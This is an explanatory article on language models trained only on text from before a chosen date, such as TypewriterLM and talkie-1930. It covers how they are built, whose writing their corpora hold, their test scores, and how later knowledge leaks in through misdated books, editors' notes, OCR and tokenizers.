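# Language models trained only on historical text, and the past values they preserve

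## What is a language model trained only on old text?

A vintage language model is one trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. The name comes from a talk by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, *Vintage Large Language Models*. Other people use "historical language model" or "time-locked model" to mean much the same thing. Since 2024, academics, AI researchers and hobbyists have built a number of them, with cutoff dates such as 1875, 1913 and 1930. A user can ask one about marriage, money or the government of India, and the answer draws on the books and newspapers of the time. Some people study these models for what they might add to historical research, and others to learn how any language model acquires the opinions in its answers.

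### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a vintage model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The team derived that vocabulary from the old books themselves, because a ready-made one would have included modern words.

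A language model starts as a large set of random numbers called parameters. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion of them. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. The penalty for each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of one in 1,024 gives ten bits. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or kind, so the model also gets better at predicting false and cruel sentences.

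This long first stage is called pretraining. TypewriterLM's corpus holds about 54 billion tokens, and the model trained on it roughly two and a half times. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if the page came from a school primer. A second, much shorter stage, called post-training, teaches the model to answer. Luo and colleagues made one conversational version of TypewriterLM with only 1,030 examples.

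The cutoff is the date after which the training data should contain no text. Given the words "The Great War ended in", a modern model will put nearly all its probability on 1918. For a model trained on text up to 1913, the most likely continuation should be 1815, because British writers used the phrase for the wars against Napoleon and nothing in the training data favours 1918. The model might still predict a European war, since many people feared one before 1914, but it cannot have learned about the Battle of the Somme.

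A model's training cutoff limits the judgements it learns from in the same way. Aimé Césaire published his *Discourse on Colonialism* in 1950 and Frantz Fanon *The Wretched of the Earth* in 1961, so neither book can have shaped what a model trained only on text up to 1913 writes about empire. Its training data may well include earlier critics of empire, such as J. A. Hobson, whose *Imperialism* came out in 1902. But their share of the data depends on what libraries kept, and the data includes nothing from the later decades in which critics of empire largely won the argument.

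The cutoff on a model's training text doesn't strictly limit what the model can write. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, language models can only output text based on their training data, which is roughly right but a bit too strong. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave their model, whose cutoff is the end of 1930, a few sample programs in Python, a programming language from 1991. Shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Most of its attempts at programming failed, and the successes were all about this simple. Still, a prompt can give a model material from after its cutoff, which matters later for attitudes as well as for code.

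### Three ways to get a voice from the past

The easiest way to imitate a voice from the past is to ask a modern model to role-play. The user tells the model to answer as someone from the period, such as a Londoner of 1913, and may paste in prose from the time as an example. The result often reflects a modern idea of the past. An article on the history site Bunk describes asking GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for a journal entry by an eighteenth-century fur trader. GPT-4 wrote of drizzle "cloaking the forest in a veil of mist and melancholy". A real trader wrote, "Fine Weather. This morning the young man that died Yesterday was buried".

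Fine-tuning goes further by continuing a finished modern model's training on old text, which changes its parameters. Langlais's *MonadGPT* (2023), an early example, is a modern chat model, Mistral-Hermes 2, trained further on 11,000 early modern texts in English, French and Latin. Its list of the planets includes the Sun, and it adds that the Moon is a planet too. Asked how to reach the Moon, it compares us to people who "would go to Heaven in a Basket". This is much more convincing than the fur trader. But the model comes with an opening prompt that instructs it to be a seventeenth-century chatbot and use archaic language, so its answers are partly role-play. Langlais also warns that some answers are in near-modern English.

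The remaining way is to train a model from scratch. MonadGPT and TypewriterLM both have 7.24 billion parameters, but MonadGPT was trained on modern text before it was trained on any early modern books. TypewriterLM's parameters began as random numbers, and it was trained only on text dated before 1914, apart from some later pages that the filters missed.

Researchers say they train models only on old text to avoid hindsight contamination, which occurs when a model has already learned what happened next and what people later thought about it. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who are among the makers of the Ranke-4B family of vintage models, compares a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war and the Holocaust. The paper argues that the model's knowledge of later events is stored in its parameters, and no prompt fully removes it. Fine-tuning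 the model on old text doesn't remove that knowledge either.

Social scientists call the factual half of this problem lookahead bias. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) developed a test for it, in which the researcher picks an event that nobody could have predicted from a given set of documents and checks whether the model "predicts" it from them. For example, if a model is given a company's earnings call from early 2019 and lists a pandemic among the risks, it is using information from later text in its training data. Sarkar and Vafa found lookahead bias both when models named companies' risk factors from their earnings calls and when they picked election winners from candidates' biographies.

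That is solid evidence for facts. For attitudes, the case rests more on reasoning about how the models are made, because an attitude can rarely be dated the way an event such as a pandemic can. Luo and colleagues concede that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their own model and would be hard to detect. There is some evidence on style. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), found that human readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's prose from genuine period prose. They doubt that fine-tuning alone will remove the risk of anachronism, but think it could be part of a solution. Göttlich and colleagues also describe work by Cheng, Kranz and Ahnert, who gave a modern model a "temporal identity" by prompting and added automatic checks for anachronisms. The group's next step is to train its own base model on dated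 text.

Training from scratch is therefore more likely to keep out later knowledge. It is also the most expensive of these methods, though the price varies enormously. Constantin (2026), in the hobbyist account *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, reports a total of about $80 for a model of 340 million parameters with a 1900 cutoff. Evans thought a state-of-the-art model might cost more than $200 million. For most projects, the loss of ability is a bigger drawback than the price. On a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions, Luo and colleagues report that TypewriterLM's base model gets 43% right, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many parameters, gets 77%. The modern English of the tests may explain some of that gap, but surely not all of it. Role-play is probably enough for anyone who wants a passable Victorian letter for a novel. Training from scratch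 makes sense when it matters that the model doesn't know what happened after its cutoff.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were fitting language models to historical periods before ChatGPT. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) used about 48,000 digitised books from the British Library, published between 1760 and 1900 and totalling some 5.1 billion tokens. The resulting models could not hold a conversation. Two of the model types, word2vec and fastText, turn each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The team trained these two only on the old books, and made separate versions from text published before 1850.

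A third kind of model, BERT, fills in a missing word in a sentence. The team started from Google's modern BERT instead of training one from scratch. They continued its training on books from before 1850, then on books from 1850–1875, 1875–1890 and 1890–1900, saving a copy at each stage. In *Living Machines* (2020), a study of sentences that describe machines as if they were alive, Coll Ardanuy, Nanni and colleagues treated the four copies as snapshots of their periods. They showed the copies filling the same blank differently, though they admit to cherry-picking the example. The BERT snapshots are therefore fine-tuned modern models, like MonadGPT, and the simpler word2vec models are the true forerunners of language models trained from scratch.

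Evans's talk, which treats 2024 as the present, applied the idea to large models that write. Several of his motives are scientific. Testing a forecasting method normally requires waiting to see what happens. With a model whose training data stops in 2019, a researcher can supply early evidence of the pandemic, ask for a forecast of the next six months, and score it at once. Researchers could also test invention by checking whether a model with a 1989 cutoff can come up with the web or quantum computing, or whether one with a 1600 cutoff can come up with Newton's laws.

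Other reasons to build these models are humanistic. Evans imagines talking with someone from 1700, famous or ordinary. He also suggests measuring the originality of works such as Shakespeare's plays and special relativity by how improbable each is under a model trained on everything written earlier. Finally, he proposes training one model on both Chinese and Western texts from a time when no scholar had access to both, and another on the Western texts alone, to see what the combination adds.

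He says zero leakage is impossible because there is "a shadow of the future on past data", meaning that what people store depends on what they care about. Later generations decided which letters to keep, which authors to reprint and which shelves to scan. Sometimes they also added their own words to the old texts. The maker of *presci-6L256d*, a tiny model with a cutoff of 1543, found later vocabulary in roughly a quarter of a sample of the raw texts. Almost all of it came from nineteenth-century translators' prefaces and other editorial matter.

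Evans expects that careful work can reduce leakage enough for the models to be interesting. This seems right for facts, but later influence on values is harder to deal with. If a library kept the reformers' books and threw out their opponents', the balance of opinion in the corpus changes, and a filter for later vocabulary won't detect it because no anachronistic words were added.

A leading model might need 50 trillion words, far more than survives from 1900, so Evans suggests in the talk training a weak model on clean old text and using it to write paraphrases for a stronger one. To save computing, he proposes training one model in chronological order on everything up to 2021, then splitting the run into two branches. One branch makes further passes over the same text and stays a 2021 model, while the other continues on text from 2022 to 2024. The models might be slightly worse, since the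 mix of text changes partway through training. Hosseini and colleagues had already trained their BERT snapshots in date order, each from the one before, but they started from a modern model.

Evans also proposes a "compartmentalized" model, which trains on text from all periods with a clear date on every document. The user then asks for a particular year. This would be cheaper than training a separate model for each date, and the model would probably be more capable. But it is close to role-play with better preparation, since the same parameters learn from the text of 1913 and 2024, and only the date labels separate the two. Evans regards it as a complement to a true vintage model because of possible contamination from later text.

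### Expressed values

Suppose a vintage model writes that married women have no need of the vote. Calling this the model's values, or the beliefs of 1913, would overstate what the output shows.

A base model continues whatever text it is given, so "the model's values" may not refer to a settled outlook. The model should argue for women's suffrage when given the opening of a suffragist pamphlet, and against it when given a hostile sermon. Post-training narrows this range to something more like a single voice, but some of the opinions may then come from the post-training rather than the old text.

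A model's cutoff is only the latest date in its corpus, a point that Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) also stresses about Levine and colleagues' model. TypewriterLM's text begins in 1700, and most of it dates from between 1800 and 1900. Nearly 98% comes from books in Harvard's library, with a tilt towards American publications. Servants, mill hands and colonial subjects wrote very few of those books. "The beliefs of 1913" is therefore an inaccurate description of the sources. Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, uses the phrase "a simulated collectivity", which is better as long as one remembers who got into print. Luo and colleagues are more careful still and claim only "one possible 1913 worldview".

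"Expressed values" is the safer term for the approvals and disapprovals in a model's output, because it leaves open whether the model believes anything. Researchers can count expressed values, compare them between models and try to change them without settling that question.

This leaves two questions. The first is how strongly the training text fixes a model's expressed values. Training on a century of old books might make them hard to change, or a thousand post-training examples, or even a sentence in the prompt, might be enough to change them. The second is what the models are useful for, which depends a good deal on the first. Göttlich and colleagues hope to use them to measure people's attitudes in periods before anyone ran surveys, which would be risky if the measurements mostly reflected the post-training. Almost every modern model learned from web text, directly or through other models'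 output, and Levine and colleagues want to know how much of what researchers believe about language models applies only to models trained on that one source.

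## Which models have been built, and whose writing are they made of?

Nearly all vintage models that can write prose date from 2025 and 2026, and most were trained only on English text. An early one, TimeCapsuleLLM by Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian, was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Trip Venturella's Mr. Chatterbox was trained on British texts published between 1837 and 1899. Michael Hla, who posts as mhla, made GPT-1900 and a related model with a slightly later cutoff. mhla's *GPT-1905* reports that the later model's training text was about 40 billion tokens of digitised books and American newspapers. The two largest vintage models are TypewriterLM and talkie-1930, the latter of which Levine and colleagues tested on Python programs.

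In 2026 a few people extended the idea to other languages. Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 in *Wieszcz-XIX*. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) covers classical Chinese up to 1840, which Chinese historians conventionally treat as the start of modern history. In *Edo-Cutoff LLM*, a pseudonymous developer, zary0, began building a model from Japanese and Chinese texts with a cutoff of 1868, the end of Japan's Edo period.

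In the table below, "× 2.6" means the model went through the text about 2.6 times during pretraining. "Weights" are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has the file containing them can run and test the model.

| Model | Makers and year | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Sources | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2025 | 1875 | up to 1.2 billion | 90 GB | London texts from 1800 on | Yes |
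| Ranke-4B | Göttlich and colleagues, 2025 | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Dated historical text | No sign of release |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Venturella, 2026 | 1899 | 340 million | – | British texts from 1837 on | Yes |
| GPT-1900 | mhla, 2026 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | about 22 billion tokens | Books, probably also US newspapers | Yes |
| talkie-1930 | Levine and colleagues, 2026 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Books, newspapers, periodicals, journals, patents, case law | Yes |
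| TypewriterLM | Luo and colleagues, 2026 | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens × 2.6 | Harvard's library (97.7%), British Library, others | Yes, with corpus |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Kocur, 2026 | 1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens × 2 | Polish periodicals and books | Yes, with corpus |
| Lüshi-1840 | Liu, 2026 | 1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion tokens × 4.8 | 12,262 Chinese books | Promised |
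| Edo-Cutoff | zary0, 2026 | 1868 | 1.07 billion | 262 million tokens of a planned 2.29 billion | Japanese woodblock books, Chinese classics | Yes, unfinished |

The token count for GPT-1900 comes from its file name. Its sources are a guess based on those of GPT-1905, which its maker describes as the same kind of model with a later cutoff. The table leaves out several hobby models, including Constantin's cheap model and Violet-1B4-Chat, which he lists. Edo-Cutoff's maker ran out of money for computing after 11% of one pass through the text, and the model cannot yet produce a coherent sentence.

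Historians have most reason to want Ranke-4B, because its five cutoffs fall on either side of the Depression, Hitler's rise and the Second World War. According to daily.dev's summary of the project's GitHub page, the team planned to publish its pretraining data, code and saved models, with a "responsible access framework" for sensitive historical content. Göttlich and colleagues also promised to add details gradually. As of early December 2026, the weights do not seem to have come out. Luo and colleagues tested four rival vintage models but not Ranke-4B, perhaps because they could not download it. Until the weights are available, outsiders mostly have to rely on the answers its makers choose to show.

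The larger successor to talkie also seems to be late. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, in the summer of 2026. In May, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed three models, all with 13 billion parameters. Liu's survey of the field, which cites pages read in October, mentions only talkie-1930. At launch, Levine and colleagues released talkie's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but not its training text, so nobody else can count whose writing is in it.

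Economists have built families of models with yearly cutoffs to avoid lookahead bias. According to Kocur, TiMaGPT consists of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on news and old revisions of Wikipedia, and ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. StoriesLM, by Sarkar, who also worked on the lookahead-bias test, goes back much further, with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963 and text from historical newspapers, according to Luo and colleagues. But its models are BERT-type, have only 110 million parameters, and can't hold a conversation.

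Yearly model families could be useful for studying attitudes as well as markets. If two models share all their training text except the newspapers of 1920, and they differ on a moral question, the difference must come from those newspapers or from chance in training. It is much harder to isolate the cause of a difference between talkie and TypewriterLM.

### What limits their ability

There isn't much old text by modern standards, and although libraries can scan more of it, the total is fixed. Willison (2024), in *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset*, reports that the Common Corpus collection holds about 927 billion tokens of public-domain books, newspapers and Wikisource pages in several languages. Levine and colleagues think they could gather well over a trillion. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images,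 audio and video (Willison, 2026), about 170 times as many as talkie.

The amount of text limits how large a model is worth training. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each parameter. Kocur points out that, by this rule, the one million words of hand-annotated Polish that linguists already had for his period would support only a useless model of about a hundred thousand parameters. His own 6.7 billion tokens support about 335 million parameters, and his largest model has 349 million. TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens would support 2.7 billion parameters, and its makers went well beyond that by going through the text more than twice. Repeating text helps, but less than adding new text would. In Kocur's runs, using a larger model helped about twice as much as making a second pass over the same data.

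The text also has to be machine-readable. Everything published in 1930 was on paper, so someone has to scan it and run OCR, which converts the page images to text. In the sample that Levine and colleagues show from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the travellers are "getting near the Emerald Cit4", and much of the rest of the sample has worse errors. A garbled word breaks into several odd tokens that no model could have predicted, and the model gets less training on the correct word.

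Levine and colleagues measured how much transcription errors hinder learning by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. Averaged over 63 tests, a model trained on conventional OCR had only 30% of the learning efficiency of a model trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the OCR with simple rules for detecting suspicious patterns of characters raised the figure to about 70% (their chart shows 68%), recovering more than half of the loss. The effect is clearly large, but they don't explain how they calculate learning efficiency, so the result doesn't show that 100 billion badly transcribed tokens are worth exactly 30 billion good ones.

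Newer OCR systems contain a modern language model and make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they also insert modern facts into the old text. This is a form of leakage, so the team is building its own OCR system from vintage material.

Kocur checked his Polish text by hand and found that an average error rate can miss the worst errors. He sampled twenty passages of about 400 characters each. In eleven, he could work out the original text, and only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. He could not reconstruct the other nine, because the OCR had read straight across two columns and interleaved their lines, or had included part of a neighboring article. The sample is small, and he worked without the page images. But such errors are to be expected in newspapers and magazines, which are printed in columns and make up most of his corpus.

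Historians of opinion would want more newspapers, which carry a precise date and cover ordinary affairs, but books scan better. Luo and colleagues keep a Harvard book only if its OCR quality score is above 92. This filter probably favours well-printed books over cheap ones on bad paper, so it may change the opinions in the corpus as well as the spelling. Kocur's cleaning drops lines with too few alphabetic words. Those lines held about half of all the digits in the text, so his models were trained on fewer price lists and tables than a Polish newspaper reader would have seen.

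#### Talkie and its modern twin

To measure how much training on old text reduces overall performance, Levine and colleagues built a modern counterpart with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training each model took about 2 × 10²² operations (6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens).

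The twin did better on average on standard tests, and its lead was clear on tests of knowledge. When the team removed questions that would have made no sense to anyone in 1930, the gap between the two models roughly halved. Talkie came close to its twin on core language understanding and numeracy. The team suspects that OCR errors and the different mix of subjects in the two corpora explain the remaining gap.

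A twin is a much fairer comparison than an arbitrary modern model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the date. Web pages differ from the talkie corpus in age, genre and subject, and they contain no OCR errors. Training another model on web text with artificial OCR errors would help separate the effect of the errors from the effect of age. For values, genre may matter more than OCR errors. If talkie and its twin answer questions about divorce differently, one reason could be that talkie was trained on law reports and newspapers, while the twin was trained on blogs and forum posts.

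#### Test scores

Luo and colleagues ran the downloadable vintage models through two multiple-choice tests. ARC contains school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks which of four endings follows. Random guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag and on each ARC set. The table also includes two modern models: GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Qwen3-4B, from 2025.

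| Model | Parameters | ARC easy | ARC challenge | HellaSwag | HellaSwag, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% | – |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% | – |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
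| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

The two smallest vintage models do hardly better than guessing. Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and beats it on science, but only just passes it on HellaSwag. None of the vintage models comes close to Qwen3-4B, which is itself a small model.

The last column shows how much of this comes from the test's wording. Luo and colleagues first removed HellaSwag questions that depend on modern knowledge, which left 5,362 scenes about topics such as cooking, fishing and family life. This hardly changed the scores. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite the scenes with older prose and settings, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". That gave 2,048 usable questions. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained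 about four points, while GPT-2 XL lost seven and Qwen3-4B lost twelve. Talkie's score also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

On the original test, talkie trails Qwen3-4B by 16 points, but on the rewritten one it trails by less than two. This suggests that much of the apparent gap in common sense comes from unfamiliarity with modern English, although a modern model wrote the old prose, and its imitation may not be equally hard for every model. The same probably isn't true of the science questions, because the vintage models lack many of the facts. Wording can also distort the results of moral questions. No reader in 1913 would have known the phrase "gender roles", so a strange answer to a question that uses it may result from the wording and be poor evidence of the attitudes in the corpus.

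Vintage models are also poor at recalling history from before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues gave each model short descriptions of historical events from Wikipedia and asked for the year and some further detail. Talkie's chat version got both right for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Mr. Chatterbox got one event right out of 492, and TimeCapsuleLLM got none. The test favours events that modern people remember, because the team kept only questions that a modern model could answer. Even allowing for this, these models are poor sources of facts about the nineteenth century. Any use they have must come from the style and patterns of judgment in their output, which a model can learn from millions of passages without memorizing any one date.

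### Whose writing it is

Nearly all of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's library, whose collection leans American, and Luo and colleagues note that the rest is mainly British. The text includes nothing from other English-speaking countries or in other languages. So when TypewriterLM answers a question about the government of India, it draws on what Americans and Britons printed about India.

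The smaller sources are more varied, but they make up very little of the corpus. The Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, contributes 39 million tokens of trial records, or about one token in 1,400. These records are one of the few places in the corpus where servants and pickpockets speak at any length, though under questioning and as recorded by a shorthand writer. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, is five times as large. No woman could sit in the House of Commons before 1918, so in these debates men argue both sides of women's suffrage.

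A Lancashire weaver's opinion of her employer reaches the corpus only if someone wrote it down and published it, and a library and a scanning project later chose the book. Göttlich and colleagues report that a scholar named Ahmad warned at their Zurich workshop that the uneven survival and digitisation of texts, and the dominance of a few languages, can carry old colonial hierarchies into the models.

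The Polish model is the best documented, because Kocur recorded where every document came from. Its "nineteenth-century Polish" is largely the language of the Galician press. The Jagiellonian Library in Kraków supplied 78.6% of the text, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. By the borders of 1914, 62% came from Austria-Hungary, mostly from Kraków and Lwów, and only 23% from the Russian Empire, where more Poles lived.

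Chance also affected which texts were included. Kocur calls Polona, the digital library of Poland's National Library, the best source for the period's press. Its server refused his requests while he was collecting text in the summer of 2026, so the corpus contains nothing from Polona. In November he found that the texts can now be downloaded without a login.

A copyright licence had a similar effect in Japan. zary0 left out a digital edition of the Chinese Buddhist canon, 4,849 texts, because its terms forbid commercial use, and calls this "a real loss", since Edo scholars read the canon widely. Liu's Chinese corpus includes Buddhist and Daoist canons and much official history and classical commentary. But Liu dropped 825 books that could not be dated, which tends to exclude poorly documented kinds of writing. Liu also repeated the most ancient texts up to two and a half times and halved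 the weight of the canons. These decisions may be sensible, but they mean that the developer partly determined the mix of opinion in the corpus.

Talkie's corpus is broader than TypewriterLM's because it includes newspapers, patents and court decisions, but its makers have not published a breakdown. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date, and they kept to English because they wanted to check the documents themselves. They hope to add other languages, partly to include a wider range of perspectives.

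Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes an Oxford project, running from September 2026 to August 2027, to train an open model on the university's digitised collections. The model may not be a vintage one, since the description mentions no cutoff. Its main attraction is that scholars have already edited and checked the texts, which should remove most OCR errors. But scholars edit the works they consider important, so the corpus could represent ordinary opinion even less well than Harvard's library books do.

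### Why a cutoff is not a date of opinion

TypewriterLM's text dates from 1700 onward and is mostly from the nineteenth century. The table below estimates the age of the average page. Luo and colleagues chart the tokens by decade but don't give the figures, so the shares are illustrative and match only their general description. Each group's age is the number of years from its middle year to 1913, and the last column multiplies the share by the age.

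| Date of text | Illustrative share | Age in 1913 (years) | Share × age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1799 | 6% | 163 | 9.8 |
| 1800s | 2% | 108 | 2.2 |
| 1810s | 3% | 98 | 2.9 |
| 1820s | 5% | 88 | 4.4 |
| 1830s | 6% | 78 | 4.7 |
| 1840s | 8% | 68 | 5.4 |
| 1850s | 10% | 58 | 5.8 |
| 1860s | 10% | 48 | 4.8 |
| 1870s | 12% | 38 | 4.6 |
| 1880s | 13% | 28 | 3.6 |
| 1890s | 14% | 18 | 2.5 |
| 1900–1913 | 11% | 6 | 0.7 |
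| **Total** | **100%** | | **51.4** |

With these shares, the average page dates from about 1862, 51 years before the cutoff. Half of the text comes from before 1870, and only a ninth from the fourteen years before the cutoff. The ideas are probably older than these dates suggest, because Luo and colleagues date a book by its year of printing, so an 1890 edition of Milton counts as text from 1890. Liu instead dates a book by when it was written.

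Suppose a reform became popular over the century, so that 10% of the passages about it are favourable before 1850, 30% from 1850 to 1889, and 60% from 1890 on. If the reform took up the same share of the text in every decade, 31.5% of the passages about it in the training data would be favourable (0.30 × 10 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.25 × 60). A historian who treated the model's answers as the opinion of 1913 would conclude that most writers opposed the reform, when most recent writers supported it.

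In practice, people write more about a reform while it is being debated. If the later texts mention it five times as often, the favourable share rises to about 46%. The average age therefore depends on the topic, and should be lower for women's suffrage, which people argued about mainly towards the end of the period, than for the duties of servants or the nature of the soul. So no single correction can turn a model's answers into those of its cutoff year.

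A cumulative corpus is a defensible picture of what an educated person in 1913 might have read, since readers then also had old books on the shelf. But those readers knew which books were old, and TypewriterLM's training data marks only where each document starts and ends, not its date. The cleaning also removes publishers' lines from title pages to get rid of later additions, which may remove some printing dates too. The model can still pick up clues from style and subject, but the data doesn't mark a sermon from 1820 as out of fashion by 1913.

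Another reason the last years before a cutoff tend to be thinly covered is that people often write about events long after they happen. In Liu's example, the Qing court compiled the official chronicle of each emperor's reign after his death, and did not finish the one for 1821 to 1850 until 1856. A corpus of books composed before 1840 therefore has good official records only up to 1820. Liu also measured what share of the six-character sequences in a later history of the dynasty occur in the training text. It was 17% for the years up to 1820, 10% for the 1830s and 2–4% after the 1840s. Liu kept 1840 in the model's name but says its coverage really ends nearer to 1820. English books about the politics of 1910 must often have appeared after 1913 too, although newspapers would fill some of that gap.

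The obvious remedy is to train only on text from a single decade or so. If a model were trained on text from 1900 to 1913, the average page would be about six years old, apart from reprints, and the model's answers would come much closer to reflecting opinion at a single date. But it would have less text to learn from, so it would have to be smaller. By the illustrative shares above, TypewriterLM's corpus has about 5.9 billion tokens from those years. At 20 tokens per parameter, that supports a model of some 300 million parameters, slightly smaller than Mr. Chatterbox, which could place just one historical event. Researchers have still trained small models on separate periods. Liu mentions a 2026 project by Fittschen and colleagues that covers five periods of English to study how the language changed.

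Newspapers could supply more text from a single decade if their OCR were better. A compromise would be to pretrain a model on everything up to 1913 and then continue training on the last ten years alone, much as Hosseini and colleagues trained their BERT snapshots period by period. The model would keep the general ability gained from the larger corpus, and its opinions would probably shift towards the later text, though how far depends on how much of the earlier training's influence persists.

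## How is later knowledge kept out, and how are leaks found?

Developers tried to keep text from after each model's cutoff out of talkie, TypewriterLM, Lüshi-1840 and Wieszcz-XIX, but later found that some had got into all four. This is temporal leakage, in which facts, wording or attitudes from after the cutoff enter a vintage model. Most of it comes from ordinary faults in how libraries date, edit and scan books. Developers can look for leaks in the text before training or in the model afterwards.

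### Wrong dates

Developers usually select documents by the year in a library catalogue, so a wrong year can let in a whole book. Kocur checked 3,978 documents that came from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and none of them could be identified from the date field.

Liu had a harder problem because the open collections of old Chinese texts carry no publication dates. In the first attempt, a program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. Liang is a surname as well as a dynasty that ended in 557, so the collected works of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, entered the corpus as a sixth-century text. The corpus was supposed to stop at 1840, but nearly all of it came from before 1644, and some came from the twentieth century.

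For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sort 9,643 books using their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. It dated 164 of them to after 1840 and classed another 245 as modern critical editions. The model supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the corpus.

Journals and other serials cause a different error. The main date in a catalogue record is the year of printing for an ordinary book, but for a serial it may be the year the series began. Luo and colleagues filtered Harvard's collection by this date, so TypewriterLM's corpus included twentieth-century volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which the catalogue dates to 1789. The remedy is to date each volume separately, and the team plans to build a finer filter for this.

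### Later additions to old books

Language models are usually trained on much later editions of very old works. *presci-6L256d* gives the example of a 1922 edition of an English arithmetic text from about 1300, in which one page can contain a Latin verse from about 1220, the Middle English commentary on it, and a marginal note by the modern editor. The developer wanted only the commentary. Liu deletes paragraphs that contain later reign names, publishers' names or modern editors' stock phrases. This removed 2.1 million characters, but one medical classic in the finished corpus still has 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

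Translations are an easily missed source of leaks, because a catalogue may give the date of the original work but not of the translation. Kocur took some of his text from Wolne Lektury, a Polish library of transcribed literature that files books by literary period. He later found 79 translations there that were still in copyright, along with 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish version from the late 1930s. These 90 documents make up 0.04% of his corpus. Also counting everything from that library by an author or translator who lived past 1918 raises the share to 0.38%. Even when the original is old enough, a later translation can introduce later attitudes, since a translator in the 1930s chooses words for servants, foreigners and women that suit readers of that time.

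Libraries and scanning companies add their own text to old books. Luo and colleagues report that TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", which it picked up from scanned pages. Their own rules remove publishers' lines on title pages, ownership stamps, library mottoes, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, editors' credits and web addresses. Stamps like these are easy to find and probably have little effect on a model's opinions.

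### Modern tools

Modern facts inserted by modern OCR systems are harder to guard against, because the book itself is old and passes every check on its date. Levine and colleagues are building a vintage OCR system to address this, while Luo and colleagues use text that the libraries had already transcribed.

The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, can also reflect modern text. Developers build its vocabulary by counting which sequences of characters are common in a sample of text. If the sample comes from the web, a word like "internet" gets its own token. zary0 calls a modern vocabulary "itself a modern prior" and so trained a new one on Edo-period text. Luo and colleagues did the same with their English books.

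A tokenizer made from modern text probably leaks little later knowledge. The model's parameters start out random, so a token that never occurs in the old text never acquires a meaning. Efficiency is the better reason to train a new tokenizer. On Edo-period Japanese, zary0's tokenizer needs 0.61 tokens per character, while the one for OpenAI's GPT-4o needs 1.04. The tiny model *presci-6L256d* uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and about 73% of the model's parameters are in its table of 50,257 tokens.

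### Searching the text for anachronisms

Because dates are unreliable, developers also search the text itself. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier they built based on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "New Deal legislation" is a three-word run that should be rare before 1931 and common afterwards. The classifier scores each document as a whole by the runs it contains, so a novel of 1850 with a preface of 1950 must be either kept with its preface or removed entirely. The team doesn't report how many documents the classifier removed or how often it was wrong.

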